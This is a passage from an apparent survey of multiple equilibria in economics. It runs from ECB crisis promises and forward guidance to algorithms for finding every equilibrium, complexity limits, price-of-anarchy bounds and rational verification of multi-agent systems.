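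This may be why the ECB's previous bond-buying programme, which it described as limited, had less lasting success. *Cheap Talk and the Efficacy of the ECB’s Securities Market Programme* (De Pooter, DeSimone and colleagues, 2015) found large effects from announcements but limited evidence that the purchases themselves lowered yields. The think tank Bruegel notes that Italian and Spanish yields fell significantly when the ECB said in August 2011 that it would actively use the programme. Yet two-year yields in both countries reached about 7% that autumn.

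### A panic ended or a risk transferred

Critics of the 2012 promise thought it made other countries' taxpayers insure Italian and Spanish debt. Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, opposed it partly for this reason. Germany's constitutional court doubted that the promise was lawful, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in 2015.

The example can also represent this view. Suppose the government could repay only 100 in a recession. It would then default even if it owed 102, so 7.8% would be the only equilibrium rate. But investors would still lend at 2% if they believed the central bank would buy their bonds at full value in a recession. The central bank would lose 52 in a recession, so its expected loss would be 5.2. Nine times out of ten, there would be no recession and an observer would see yields fall without any purchases, just as if the announcement had ended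 a panic.

Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found that after the ECB's announcement, the gap between a country's yields and Germany's narrowed most where it had been widest, although government debt kept rising relative to national income. They concluded that fear had driven yields up. But free insurance is also worth most to the riskiest borrowers, which weakens this evidence. Italy and Spain remained in recession well into 2013 without needing the programme, which seems to be stronger evidence for the panic explanation in those years. The ECB began buying large amounts of government debt under another programme in 2015, so we can learn little about the effect of the original promise from later yields.

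### What makes a threat credible

Marco Bassetto argued in 2005 that a complete government policy must specify how the government will respond to anything people might do, not only what it will do in equilibrium. The government must also be able to carry out each response in the situation it would then face. For example, a government can't promise to keep spending whatever happens if, in some cases, nobody would lend to it and it couldn't raise enough tax.

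Andrew Atkeson, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe applied the same requirement to central banks in *Sophisticated Monetary Policies* (2010). After any departure from the desired path, the central bank's policy must still allow an outcome in which markets clear and people choose sensibly. This excludes the kind of threat Cochrane criticised, in which a government rules out inflation by promising two incompatible things.

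Their alternative relies on the incentives of individual firms. Suppose that the bank wants 2% inflation and that firms set their prices before it sets policy. If firms raised prices by 5% on average, the bank would tighten policy until any single firm would have done better to raise its price by only 2%. A firm that foresees this response has no reason to join the others in raising prices by 5%, so no firm does. The bank's response is feasible, and it doesn't depend on inflation exploding. However, as with a successful Taylor rule, the data won't show the response, because the policy prevents the events that would trigger it.

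In 2012 the ECB specified a good deal, including which bonds it would buy and how its claims would rank, but the conditions it set for governments were the weak point. The ECB said it would stop buying the bonds of a government that broke them, but stopping could have restarted the crisis it had intervened to end. Investors might reasonably have expected it to keep buying, and a government that knew this would have had less reason to comply. No country tested this. The ECB has since added a second standing promise, the Transmission Protection Instrument, intended for "unwarranted, disorderly market dynamics". Banque de France's *Monetary policy decisions* (2026) lists it as still available in September 2026.

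### Promises about future interest rates

With interest rates near zero after 2008, central banks had little room to cut further and made heavy use of forward guidance, which is communication about future rates. In the standard New Keynesian model, such guidance has implausibly large effects.

In the earlier version of that model, with β = 0.99, κ = 0.1, σ = 1 and quarterly periods, suppose the bank promises to cut its rate by one point for a single quarter at some future date. It will keep the rate at its normal level until then, and the economy will be back to normal afterwards. In the quarter of the cut, output is 1% higher and inflation is 0.1 points higher. One quarter earlier, households expect both effects, so they raise spending by 1.1%, and firms raise prices enough to add about 0.2 points to inflation. The effects are larger the further back one goes, eventually growing by a factor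 of about 1.36 per quarter.

| Quarters until the cut | Rise in output today, standard model | Level-1 reasoning | Expectations shrunk by 30% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 2.15% | 0.95% | 0.52% |
| 8 | 7.07% | 0.91% | 0.41% |
| 12 | 24.40% | 0.88% | 0.34% |

A promise to cut interest rates for one quarter three years from now thus has 24 times the effect of an immediate cut. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named this the forward guidance puzzle.

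The large numbers come from long chains of reasoning about other people. A level-1 household, which expects others to behave as before, responds to the lower interest rate but expects no change in inflation or its own income, so the promise has a slightly weaker effect the further ahead it applies. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning found that level-k reasoning reduces the effect much more when households face limits on borrowing. The last column uses Xavier Gabaix's idea that people expect next quarter's departures from normal to be smaller than they will be.

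Least-squares learners who forecast only from past data don't react to an announced rate change until it happens. This seems to understate the response to announcements, since bond prices respond to guidance within minutes. People evidently use announcements, but probably don't work out all their consequences.

Equilibrium selection also contributes to the puzzle. While the interest rate doesn't respond to inflation, many bounded paths are consistent with rational expectations, and the calculation uses the one on which everything is exactly normal after the cut. Cochrane has shown that on other paths the cut has only modest effects today and inflation is slightly away from normal afterwards, so the puzzle doesn't arise if one of those paths is selected.

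### Holding the interest rate fixed

The factor of 1.36 is also the largest eigenvalue of the T-map when the bank holds its rate fixed, so people can't learn the equilibrium. With Gabaix's correction, shrinking expectations by 30% a quarter reduces the factor to about 0.95. This weakens the effect of promises about the distant future and makes the equilibrium learnable.

Neo-Fisherian economists believe that a central bank can raise inflation by raising its interest rate and keeping it there. Evans notes that Cochrane and Stephen Williamson, who defend this view, accept that many rational expectations paths are possible after such a change. They argue that all of these paths converge to the higher inflation rate.

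The learning argument against them is the one in the earlier example with a fixed rate of 4%, where people who expect too little inflation see even less. Evans and McGough find the same instability when households plan over long horizons. García-Schmidt and Woodford reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people learn from data. In their model, people who reflect for a limited time expect a long spell of low rates to raise inflation.

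Cochrane's best evidence is that US inflation stayed low and steady while the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015. If fixed rates were unstable, he argues, inflation should have spiralled up or down. But if people learn with a constant gain of 0.02 a quarter and the factor is 1.36, a mistaken belief grows by only about 23% in seven years. Japan is a harder case for the learning view because its rates were close to zero for most of 25 years, long enough for a mistake to roughly double.

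Turkey's experience is evidence against the neo-Fisherian view. Its central bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021, and annual inflation rose from about 20% to 85% within roughly a year. Neo-Fisherians can reply that people didn't expect the lower rate to last. Martín Uribe's estimates for the United States suggest that permanent increases in the interest rate raise inflation quickly, while temporary ones lower it. But a central bank can't make people believe that a change is permanent just by announcing it. So the practical case for raising rates to increase inflation is weak, even if interest rates and inflation do move together in the long run.

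### Announcing how policy will respond

An announcement can also make an equilibrium learnable. In *Central Bank Communication and Expectations Stabilization*, Eusepi and Preston (2007) study an economy in which people don't know how the central bank sets interest rates. Without communication, learning can move the economy away from equilibrium even if the bank follows the Taylor principle.

Spending depends on interest rates over many years, which people have to forecast. Suppose households come to expect an extra point of inflation for several years. If they know that the central bank will raise its interest rate by 1.5 points in response, they expect real rates to be half a point higher and spend less. If they forecast interest rates only from past data, they may expect little change in them. They then expect real rates to be almost a point lower, so they spend more, and inflation rises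 as they expected.

Eusepi and Preston compare three remedies. Publishing the exact rule makes the Taylor principle sufficient again. Naming only the variables the bank responds to has the same effect, because people can estimate the size of the response themselves. Publishing only the inflation target doesn't work when shocks are persistent. In *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning* (2023), they argue that a central bank can choose its policy so that people converge to a desirable equilibrium.

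William Branch and Evans found in 2017 that changing a target can itself cause problems. After an increase, inflation exceeds people's forecasts several times in a row, and constant-gain learners may come to believe that each period's inflation carries over fully to the next. If the bank raises its rate by only 1.1 points for each point of inflation, that belief causes about 91% of inflation to carry over, which is close enough to sustain the mistake for a long time. If the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points instead, 67% carries over, and people notice the mistake sooner. The problem doesn't arise if people trust the new target enough to use it as the average in their forecasts.

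Laboratory evidence also suggests that an announcement's effect depends on its content. *Central Bank Communication That Works* (2019) reports that communication stabilised individual forecasts and the experimental economy. Telling subjects about past interest-rate changes helped most, while guidance about future rates had less consistent effects.

### When a noisy announcement does harm

A public statement can make outcomes worse even if there is only one equilibrium. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin modeled people who want their actions to match both the state of the economy and what others do. Each person has a private estimate of the economy, and everyone sees the same public estimate. The public estimate also helps people predict what others will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

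Suppose people put a weight of 3/4 on matching others and 1/4 on matching the state of the economy. Each person's private estimate of that state has an error variance of 1, and the public estimate has an error variance of 8. The most accurate combination would give the public estimate a weight of 1/9, but in equilibrium people give it 1/3. The average squared error of their actions relative to the true state is then 1.33, compared with 1 if there were no public estimate.

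Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this result holds only if the central bank is very inaccurate. In Morris and Shin's model, a small improvement in public information can do harm only if public information is less than one eighth as precise as private information. A public estimate at least as precise as private ones is always better than none. In the example, a public error with a variance of 1 reduces the average squared error to 0.68. Central banks employ large forecasting staffs, so Svensson took the model as an argument for openness.

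Woodford added that Morris and Shin had assumed people gain from matching others only at someone else's expense. If coordination benefits society as a whole, the extra weight on public information may be useful. Their original warning therefore applies to a narrow case. Morris and Shin raised a more persuasive concern in 2005, when they argued that a central bank learns less about the economy from market prices if traders rely too heavily on what the bank has told them.

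### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Kevin Warsh made much the same argument on 17 June 2026, at his first press conference as chairman of the Federal Reserve. In the Fed's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), he calls market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and complains that they lose this value when markets only reflect back what the bank has said. The same day, the Fed dropped forward guidance from its policy statement, which shrank from 341 words in April to about 130, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting* (2026).

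Its policymakers disagreed about whether the change should last. Warsh said that some thought guidance was unsuitable at that moment, while others opposed it in general. He didn't publish his own interest rate forecast, but his colleagues still published theirs, and a reporter pointed out that markets were treating these forecasts as guidance. Warsh replied that the forecasters had used pencils with big erasers. He appointed a task force on communication and expected most of his new task forces to finish by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that he considers guidance more effective in financial crises and downturns.

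The ECB had already become cautious by October 2025, when it described its approach as "data-dependent and meeting-by-meeting" and declined to commit in advance to a path for interest rates. It kept this position when it raised rates in 2026, Funds Society reports.

A central bank can follow Eusepi and Preston's advice without promising a particular path, provided people understand how it will respond to new data. In its June statement, the Federal Reserve promised to "deliver price stability" but didn't explain what would lead it to raise rates. People can still learn something from its past decisions and from disagreements among its policymakers. In July the bank used the same short format, but Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side Comparison July 2026* (2026) records that three members voted against the decision because they wanted to raise the rate by a quarter of a point immediately.

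## Computing every equilibrium of a model

A central bank that wants to keep people away from a bad equilibrium first has to know that the equilibrium exists. Most solvers stop after finding one equilibrium, so they do not show whether the model has others.

Economists often restart the solver from many points to see whether it returns the same answer each time, but this can miss equilibria. In Heitzig's startup example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 come true, a solver that uses repeated forecasting reaches 0.8 only if it starts exactly there, so a thousand random starts would almost certainly miss it. Newton's method, which extends the slope of a curve to estimate where it reaches zero, finds 0.8 only from some starts. If 1% of starting points lead to an equilibrium, a hundred random starts miss it about 37% of the time, and usually nobody knows what share of starting points lead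 to it.

A solver evaluates the feedback map only at the points it tries. Between any two of them, a continuous map could cross the 45-degree line twice more. In *Computing All Solutions to Polynomial Equations in Economics*, Kubler, Schmedders and Renner (2014) conclude that no method can find all equilibria of every type of model. Proving that a list of equilibria is complete requires knowing something about the map between the points, such as that it is a polynomial or that its slope stays within some limit.

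### Polynomial models and Gröbner bases

In the startup example, multiplying out Heitzig's formula and rescaling it shows that a forecast p comes true when h(p) = 0, where

h(p) = 3p⁴ − 4.4p³ + 0.87p² + 0.674p − 0.072.

A polynomial of degree four has at most four roots, so a solver that has found 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and −1/3 has found them all. We can discard −1/3 because it isn't a probability.

For a system of polynomial equations in several variables, a Gröbner basis gives another system that has exactly the same solutions but is easier to solve. Kubler and Schmedders (2010), in *Tackling Multiplicity of Equilibria with Grobner Bases*, rely on the Shape Lemma. Under mild assumptions, the new system has one equation in a single variable, and the other equations give the remaining variables in terms of that one.

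Suppose, for example, that there are two markets, and the outcome in each is the square of the outcome in the other, so x = y² and y = x². The new system is

y⁴ − y = 0 and x = y².

The first equation factors into y(y − 1)(y² + y + 1) = 0. The last factor has no real roots, so the only equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Substitution is enough here, but Buchberger's algorithm, which many algebra programs include, also works when no equation can be solved directly for one variable.

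*Competitive Equilibria in Semi-Algebraic Economies* (Kubler and Schmedders, 2010) shows that the calculation is exact for competitive markets of this kind if the inputs are fractions or whole numbers. The solver then discards roots that violate inequalities, such as those with negative prices, which may leave few roots. *Multiplicity of Competitive Equilibria in Semi-Algebraic Exchange Economies*, by Schmedders and a co-author, gives examples that have few real solutions however high the degree of the equations.

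Gröbner bases can become enormous, so the method suits only fairly small systems. But it can keep a model's parameters as symbols and show where the number of equilibria changes. Schmedders and a co-author also develop a test that can show that equilibrium is unique for a range of preferences and endowments at once.

### Following all paths or only one

All-solution homotopy can handle larger polynomial systems. It starts from an easy system whose solutions are all known and gradually changes it into the system of interest. For the startup polynomial, the easy equation could be p⁴ = 1, which has the four complex solutions 1, −1, i and −i. The program solves

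(1 − t)c(p⁴ − 1) + t × h(p) = 0

while t rises from 0 to 1, and follows each of the four solutions as it moves. If c is a randomly chosen complex number, the probability is one that no two paths meet before the end. The four paths then lead to the four roots of h.

The usual number of paths for a system of polynomial equations is the product of the equations' degrees. Ten cubic equations have 59,049 paths and twenty have about 3.5 billion, though separate computers can follow different paths. Judd, Renner and Schmedders (2012), in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies*, used such techniques to compute all equilibria of several static and dynamic games. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the program follows each path correctly. The program can jump to a nearby path, so a strict proof also needs error bounds along each path. A continuum of equilibria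 also needs special treatment.

In 2010, David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and co-authors used a different kind of homotopy to study two competing firms whose costs fall as they gain experience and rise as they forget. They started from a known equilibrium and followed it as the rate of forgetting changed. Such a path can bend back on itself and pass through several equilibria at the same rate of forgetting, and they found multiple equilibria in many cases. But the path reaches only equilibria connected to its starting point.

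A variant of the startup example shows what it can miss. Suppose investors' behaviour depends on a parameter t, and a forecast comes true when

(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)[(p − 0.85)² + 0.1(1 − t)² − 0.0025] = 0.

At t = 1 this is the original economy. At t = 0 the only equilibrium is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 as t rises to 1. The other two equilibria appear at t ≈ 0.84, when the square bracket first reaches zero, and lie on a closed loop that never touches this path. A program that followed the path perfectly would therefore find only one of the three equilibria. Varying a second parameter may reveal the loop, but it doesn't prove that there are no more equilibria.

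### An interval step on the startup example

Interval methods also work for maps that aren't polynomials. The program calculates bounds on h over a whole range of forecasts. If the bounds exclude zero, that range contains no equilibrium.

For forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4, 3p⁴ lies between 0.024 and 0.077, −4.4p³ lies between −0.282 and −0.118, and so on. Adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately shows that h is between −0.05 and 0.30. These bounds include zero, so they don't rule out an equilibrium, and the program splits the range of forecasts in half.

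| Forecasts | Bounds on h | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.30 | undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.20 | no equilibrium |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | 0.03 to 0.23 | no equilibrium |

The bounds over the full range were too wide because they combined the lowest value of one term with the lowest value of another, even though these occur at different forecasts. Splitting the range reduces this error.

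Near an equilibrium, bounds on the slope are more useful. Between 0.06 and 0.16, the slope of h stays between 0.44 and 0.96. At the midpoint, 0.11, h is about 0.00725, so it must reach zero between 0.0075 and 0.0165 to the left of the midpoint. This puts the root between 0.093 and 0.103. Because this range lies inside the old one, there is exactly one equilibrium between 0.06 and 0.16. Repeating the step narrows the range further.

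The program continues until it has classified the whole range from 0 to 1. This takes more work between 0.8 and 0.9, where h stays within about 0.007 of zero. With the crude bounds in the table, the program needs ranges less than a thousandth wide to rule out a third equilibrium between those two, though bounds on the slope would allow wider ones.

If the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, the finished list is proven correct. The program needs a formula or a limit on the slope, and a bounded region that contains every equilibrium. If the map touches the 45-degree line without crossing it, the program may never determine whether a small range there contains an equilibrium. The number of variables is usually the main obstacle, since dividing each of ten variables into 100 parts gives 10²⁰ boxes.

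### Sets of continuation values

In a dynamic game, what players do today depends on what they expect later, and there may be too many equilibria to list. In 1990 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to calculate the set of equilibrium payoffs instead. Their method uses continuation values, the average payoffs players expect from the next period onwards.

The method starts with a set W that contains every possible continuation value. It then calculates B(W), the set of all payoffs players could get today if continuation values came from W and no player could gain by deviating. Payoffs outside B(W) can't occur in equilibrium. Replacing W with B(W) and repeating the calculation gives smaller and smaller sets, which under standard conditions converge to exactly the set of equilibrium payoffs. This is similar to Tarski's theorem, where iterating from the highest forecast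 leads down to the greatest fixed point, but here the fixed point is a set.

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every month. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 0 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other loses 1. Firms weight this month's profit by 0.7 and average profit afterwards by 0.3. For simplicity, we consider only equilibria in which both firms always charge the same price as each other, so each firm's average profit is between 0 and 2.

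A firm that keeps its price high gets at most 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2. If it undercuts its rival, it gets at least 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. Both firms must therefore charge the low price, and average profit can be at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The next rounds lower this limit to 0.18 and 0.054, and it approaches zero. If firms instead weight the present and the future equally, keeping the price high can give 2 and undercutting can give as little as 1.5. High prices are then possible, and the set stays at 0 to 2 from the start. (Firms may need a public random signal to reach some of the profits in between.)

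In larger games, a computer can't store these sets exactly. Kenneth Judd, Sevin Yeltekin and James Conklin (2003) approximate them with polygons, or with similar shapes in more dimensions. They use an outer approximation, which contains every equilibrium payoff and perhaps some others, and an inner one, which contains only equilibrium payoffs. Proving something about every equilibrium requires the outer approximation, which remains valid even if the calculation stops early. In the pricing example, the first round already excludes high prices. The inner approximation can show that an outcome is possible but may miss others. The gap between the two shows how precise the answer is. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of players.

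### A formula for all the sunspots

A linear model with sunspots also has infinitely many equilibria, but a formula can describe them all. Take the New Keynesian example in which the bank responds weakly to inflation (φπ = 0.8), and add an unpredictable demand shock ε(t) to the output equation. The model has one unstable root, which gives one condition for a path to stay bounded:

y(t) = 1.06π(t) + 0.83ε(t).

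Substituting this into the equation for inflation gives

π(t+1) = 0.90π(t) − 0.08ε(t) + e(t+1),

where e(t+1) is the surprise in inflation. Output and inflation can both surprise people, but there is only one condition, so one surprise remains free. The usual way to write it is

e(t) = mε(t) + ζ(t),

where m is any number and ζ is any sunspot signal that is unpredictable and uncorrelated with the demand shock. Each choice of m and ζ gives one equilibrium. Setting ζ to zero removes the sunspots but still leaves m free, so inflation can respond to the same demand shock in infinitely many ways. As Okano notes, Lubik and Schorfheide have analysed the dimension of such families.

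The formula covers every bounded solution of this type, but for any limit on how much inflation varies, some choice of m or ζ makes it vary more. To prove that inflation stays within a given range, one must therefore limit m and ζ on other grounds and check that the linear approximation is still accurate over that range.

### How hard it is to find one equilibrium, or a second

These methods slow down sharply as models grow, and complexity theory suggests that this is partly unavoidable. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and later Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even in games with two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, for a reason similar to why, on a map where each junction has at most one road in and one road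 out, anyone who starts at the beginning of a road must eventually reach its end. But the road may be exponentially long, and no known shortcut always works.

Finding out whether there is a second equilibrium is harder in a different way, because a first equilibrium always exists but a second may not. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that this problem is NP-hard for two-player games, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method. A proposed second equilibrium is easy to check, but in general there is no known short proof that one doesn't exist. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that counting equilibria is at least as hard.

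Retraining a predictive model has a similar limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding a performatively stable model becomes PPAD-complete once the ratio in Perdomo and colleagues' contraction condition is just above 1, even with a squared-error loss and a straight-line response to predictions. For a solution accurate to within δ, the problem is hard in the worst case at a ratio of about 1 + 68δ, or 1.07 when δ is 0.001.

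The proof shows why the threshold is so close to 1. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and replace it with a map that moves only a small fraction λ of the way from x to T(x):

G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

G has the same fixed points as T, and its ratio can be made as close to 1 as one likes, but G also moves every point less. With λ = 0.01, if G moves a point by 0.001, T moves it by 0.1, so finding a good approximate fixed point of T through G requires much greater accuracy. This is why the threshold depends on δ. The paper gives a method that remains efficient even at high accuracy if the ratio exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of δ⁴.

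The paper also proves a limit without relying on unproved assumptions. Developers who can learn how people respond only by deploying a model and retraining it may need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This limit seems the most relevant to real deployments, where developers rarely have a formula for people's responses. It applies to finding a single stable model, and Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures avoid it.

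Contraction may not be enough either if the distance between models is the largest difference in any one parameter, because finding a stable model to very high accuracy can then be as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a long-standing open problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games, which are slower than polynomial ones but much faster than exponential ones. These algorithms weaken the evidence that such stable models are hard to find, but they don't provide a way to find them.

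### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some other lower bounds for equilibria assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some positive c. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the result, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, is also false.

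| Problem | What the lower bound assumes | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one Nash equilibrium, or a stable model just above the threshold | PPAD has no efficient algorithm | unaffected |
| Deciding whether a second Nash equilibrium exists | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| Finding a stable model only by retraining | nothing | unaffected |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff | ETH | has lost its basis |
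| Finding any approximate equilibrium of a two-player game | a version of ETH for PPAD | not refuted |

The fourth row refers to a 2015 result by Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein, who showed that the known algorithm for this problem is close to the fastest possible if ETH holds. A faster one may now exist, but the refutation of ETH doesn't provide it. Computational Complexity points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Also, the new algorithm divides the exponent by somewhat less than the square root of log n, ignoring constant factors. The 2015 argument would therefore still give nearly the same bound under a weaker assumption that allows savings of this size.

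The last row refers to Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 result. It assumes a hypothesis about the road-following problem instead of 3-SAT, and the usual form of that hypothesis already allows savings of this size in the exponent.

Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, asks whether a game in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others has an equilibrium where nobody randomises. Two of the paper's algorithms are optimal if pw-SETH, a variant of SETH, holds. SETH implies pw-SETH, so SETH's failure removes one reason to believe pw-SETH. It doesn't refute pw-SETH, because the variant measures difficulty by how interconnected the conditions are, not by the number of variables.

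The refutation won't make equilibrium solvers faster in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

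## Guarantees that hold at every equilibrium

A proof can sometimes show that a guarantee holds at every equilibrium without finding any of them, which is useful for large models, where listing all the equilibria may take too long. Most such results come from computer scientists who study games in which people or programs share roads, servers or markets.

### The price of anarchy

Suppose commuters can choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a fraction x of the commuters use it. (Arthur Pigou described a case like this in 1920.) The second road never takes longer than the first, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and travels for an hour. If half the commuters used each road, those on the first would travel for an hour and those on the second for 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The average travel time in equilibrium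 is therefore 4/3 of the lowest possible average.

The price of anarchy is this ratio, calculated for the worst equilibrium if there are several. Hoefer's *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* contrasts it with the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every road network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. Pigou's two-road network reaches this maximum.

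If individual drivers are large enough to affect traffic, the ratio can reach 5/2. In a standard example, three vans use six roads, and each road takes as many minutes as there are vans on it.

| Van | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their short routes, each needs 2 minutes, and a van that switched would need 6. If all three take their long routes, each needs 5 minutes, and a van that switched would still need 5. Both outcomes are equilibria, with total times of 6 and 15 minutes. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 5/2.

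### Smoothness and no-regret learning

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found that many proofs of such bounds have the same structure. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the best outcome. Imagine that each player in turn switches alone from their choice in s to their choice in s*, and add up the costs that the switching players would face. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, this sum is at most

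λC(s*) + μC(s).

If s is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the sum. Hence C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and if μ is below 1,

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

Games like the one with the vans are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives the bound of 5/2. The three vans' times would total 15 minutes if each switched alone, and 5/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 15 = 15, so the inequality holds with equality. For traffic made up of negligible drivers, *Learning in Games* (2016) gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 4/3.

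The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to rule out a gain from switching to one particular choice. It therefore also works for players who never reach an equilibrium but satisfy that condition on average. A player has no regret if, in the long run, their average cost is no higher than it would have been under the best single choice in hindsight. Simple algorithms achieve this by learning from the player's own experience. If all players have no regret, averaging the inequality over time gives the same bound for their average total cost.

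Such players may never settle on one outcome. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players using the same resource. If all four choose differently, each has a cost of 1. But they can cycle forever through outcomes in which exactly two of them share a resource. Each player's cost then averages 1.5, and none has any regret.

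The bound also covers outcomes that people coordinate through random signals. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by ignoring their signal. The proof needs only one case of this, that nobody gains by always making the choice they would make in the best outcome. If the vans toss a coin to decide between their two equilibria, their total time averages 10.5 minutes. No sunspot that they would willingly follow, public or private, could raise the average above 15 minutes.

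### Where the bound weakens or fails

The bound loosens gradually as the vans move away from equilibrium. If no van's time is more than 10% above what it could get by switching, the total time is at most about 2.9 times the best possible. If no van could cut its time by more than half by switching, the total is at most 10 times the best possible.

People who respond only to the last outcome may have a lot of regret, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Suppose ten drivers choose among ten roads with the same cost rule as before. If all ten were on road 1 yesterday, the other roads look empty, so they may all move to road 2 today and road 3 tomorrow. Each then needs 10 minutes a day, when 1 minute was possible. A driver who had stayed on one road would have needed 1.9 minutes on average. *Why Study the Price of Anarchy?* (Communications of the ACM, 2012) makes the general point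 that smoothness may not be enough to analyse players who keep switching to their best response.

The guarantee depends on how steeply costs rise with use. If Pigou's second road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it is fast until it is nearly full, the ratio rises to about 3.5. Some games have no smoothness bound. In Roughgarden's example of players who build a network together, everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to their strategy in the best network while the others keep theirs from a bad equilibrium, this may disconnect the network and make the sum in the smoothness condition infinite.

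A good ratio doesn't limit how unevenly losses are shared. In Diamond's bank, depositors receive a total of 168 if only 25 withdraw early and 100 in a full run. The run preserves about 60% of the total, but 22 of the 100 depositors get nothing. For no-regret players, the bound also applies only to the average over time, so outcomes can be very bad in one period if they are good in enough others.

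To apply the theorem, one has to judge outcomes by total cost and know what kind of cost functions people face. The layout of the network and the number of drivers don't matter. The basic result for learners also assumes that everyone's payoffs stay the same from round to round, though *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends it to people whose valuations are drawn again each round.

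### Rational verification

Engineers often want a guarantee about events, such as that two robots never collide. Model checking, a standard method in computer science, tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system. This test may be too strict for a system of self-interested agents, because in many runs some agent acts against its own goals. Rational verification checks the property only in runs that an equilibrium can produce.

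*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for this called EVE. The user supplies a model of the agents, a goal for each agent and a property to check. Goals and properties are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. EVE can then check whether the property holds in at least one Nash equilibrium or in all of them.

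In one of their examples, two robots start at opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, and each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner eventually. They must move at every step. In one layout, each robot has room to move back and forth while the other passes, so there is an equilibrium without a collision. A run in which they occupy the same square and then both reach their target corners is also an equilibrium, because both goals are met and neither includes avoiding collisions. The property "they never collide" therefore holds in some equilibrium but not in all.

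To check whether a property holds at every equilibrium, EVE searches for an equilibrium that violates it and reports any it finds as a counterexample. If the game has no equilibrium, the property passes the check, even though the model then makes no prediction.

Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, shows that a system tested against all rational responses could pass by making rational responses impossible. In his example, another player wants to make a certain move eventually, but the system rewards that player more for waiting longer. Whatever delay the player chooses, a longer one would be better, so the player has no best response. Any property then holds "against all rational responses" because there are none. For games where players care about their long-run average payoff, Brice proposes testing the system against every response that is as close to rational as the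 game allows.

The answer to a rational verification problem is exact, with no factor like 4/3, but it can take a long time to compute. When all goals are temporal-logic formulas, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formulas. In one test, the agents were servers that exchange updates and answer clients. EVE checked a property of all equilibria in 0.08 seconds with two servers and 336 seconds with six. With seven, it reached the two-hour time limit without finishing.

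Checking the properties of equilibria is easier when agents have simpler goals. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that if agents care about average payoffs, deciding whether some equilibrium has a temporal-logic property is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as ordinary model checking in that logic. If agents can't observe everything that happens, no algorithm solves the problem in general.

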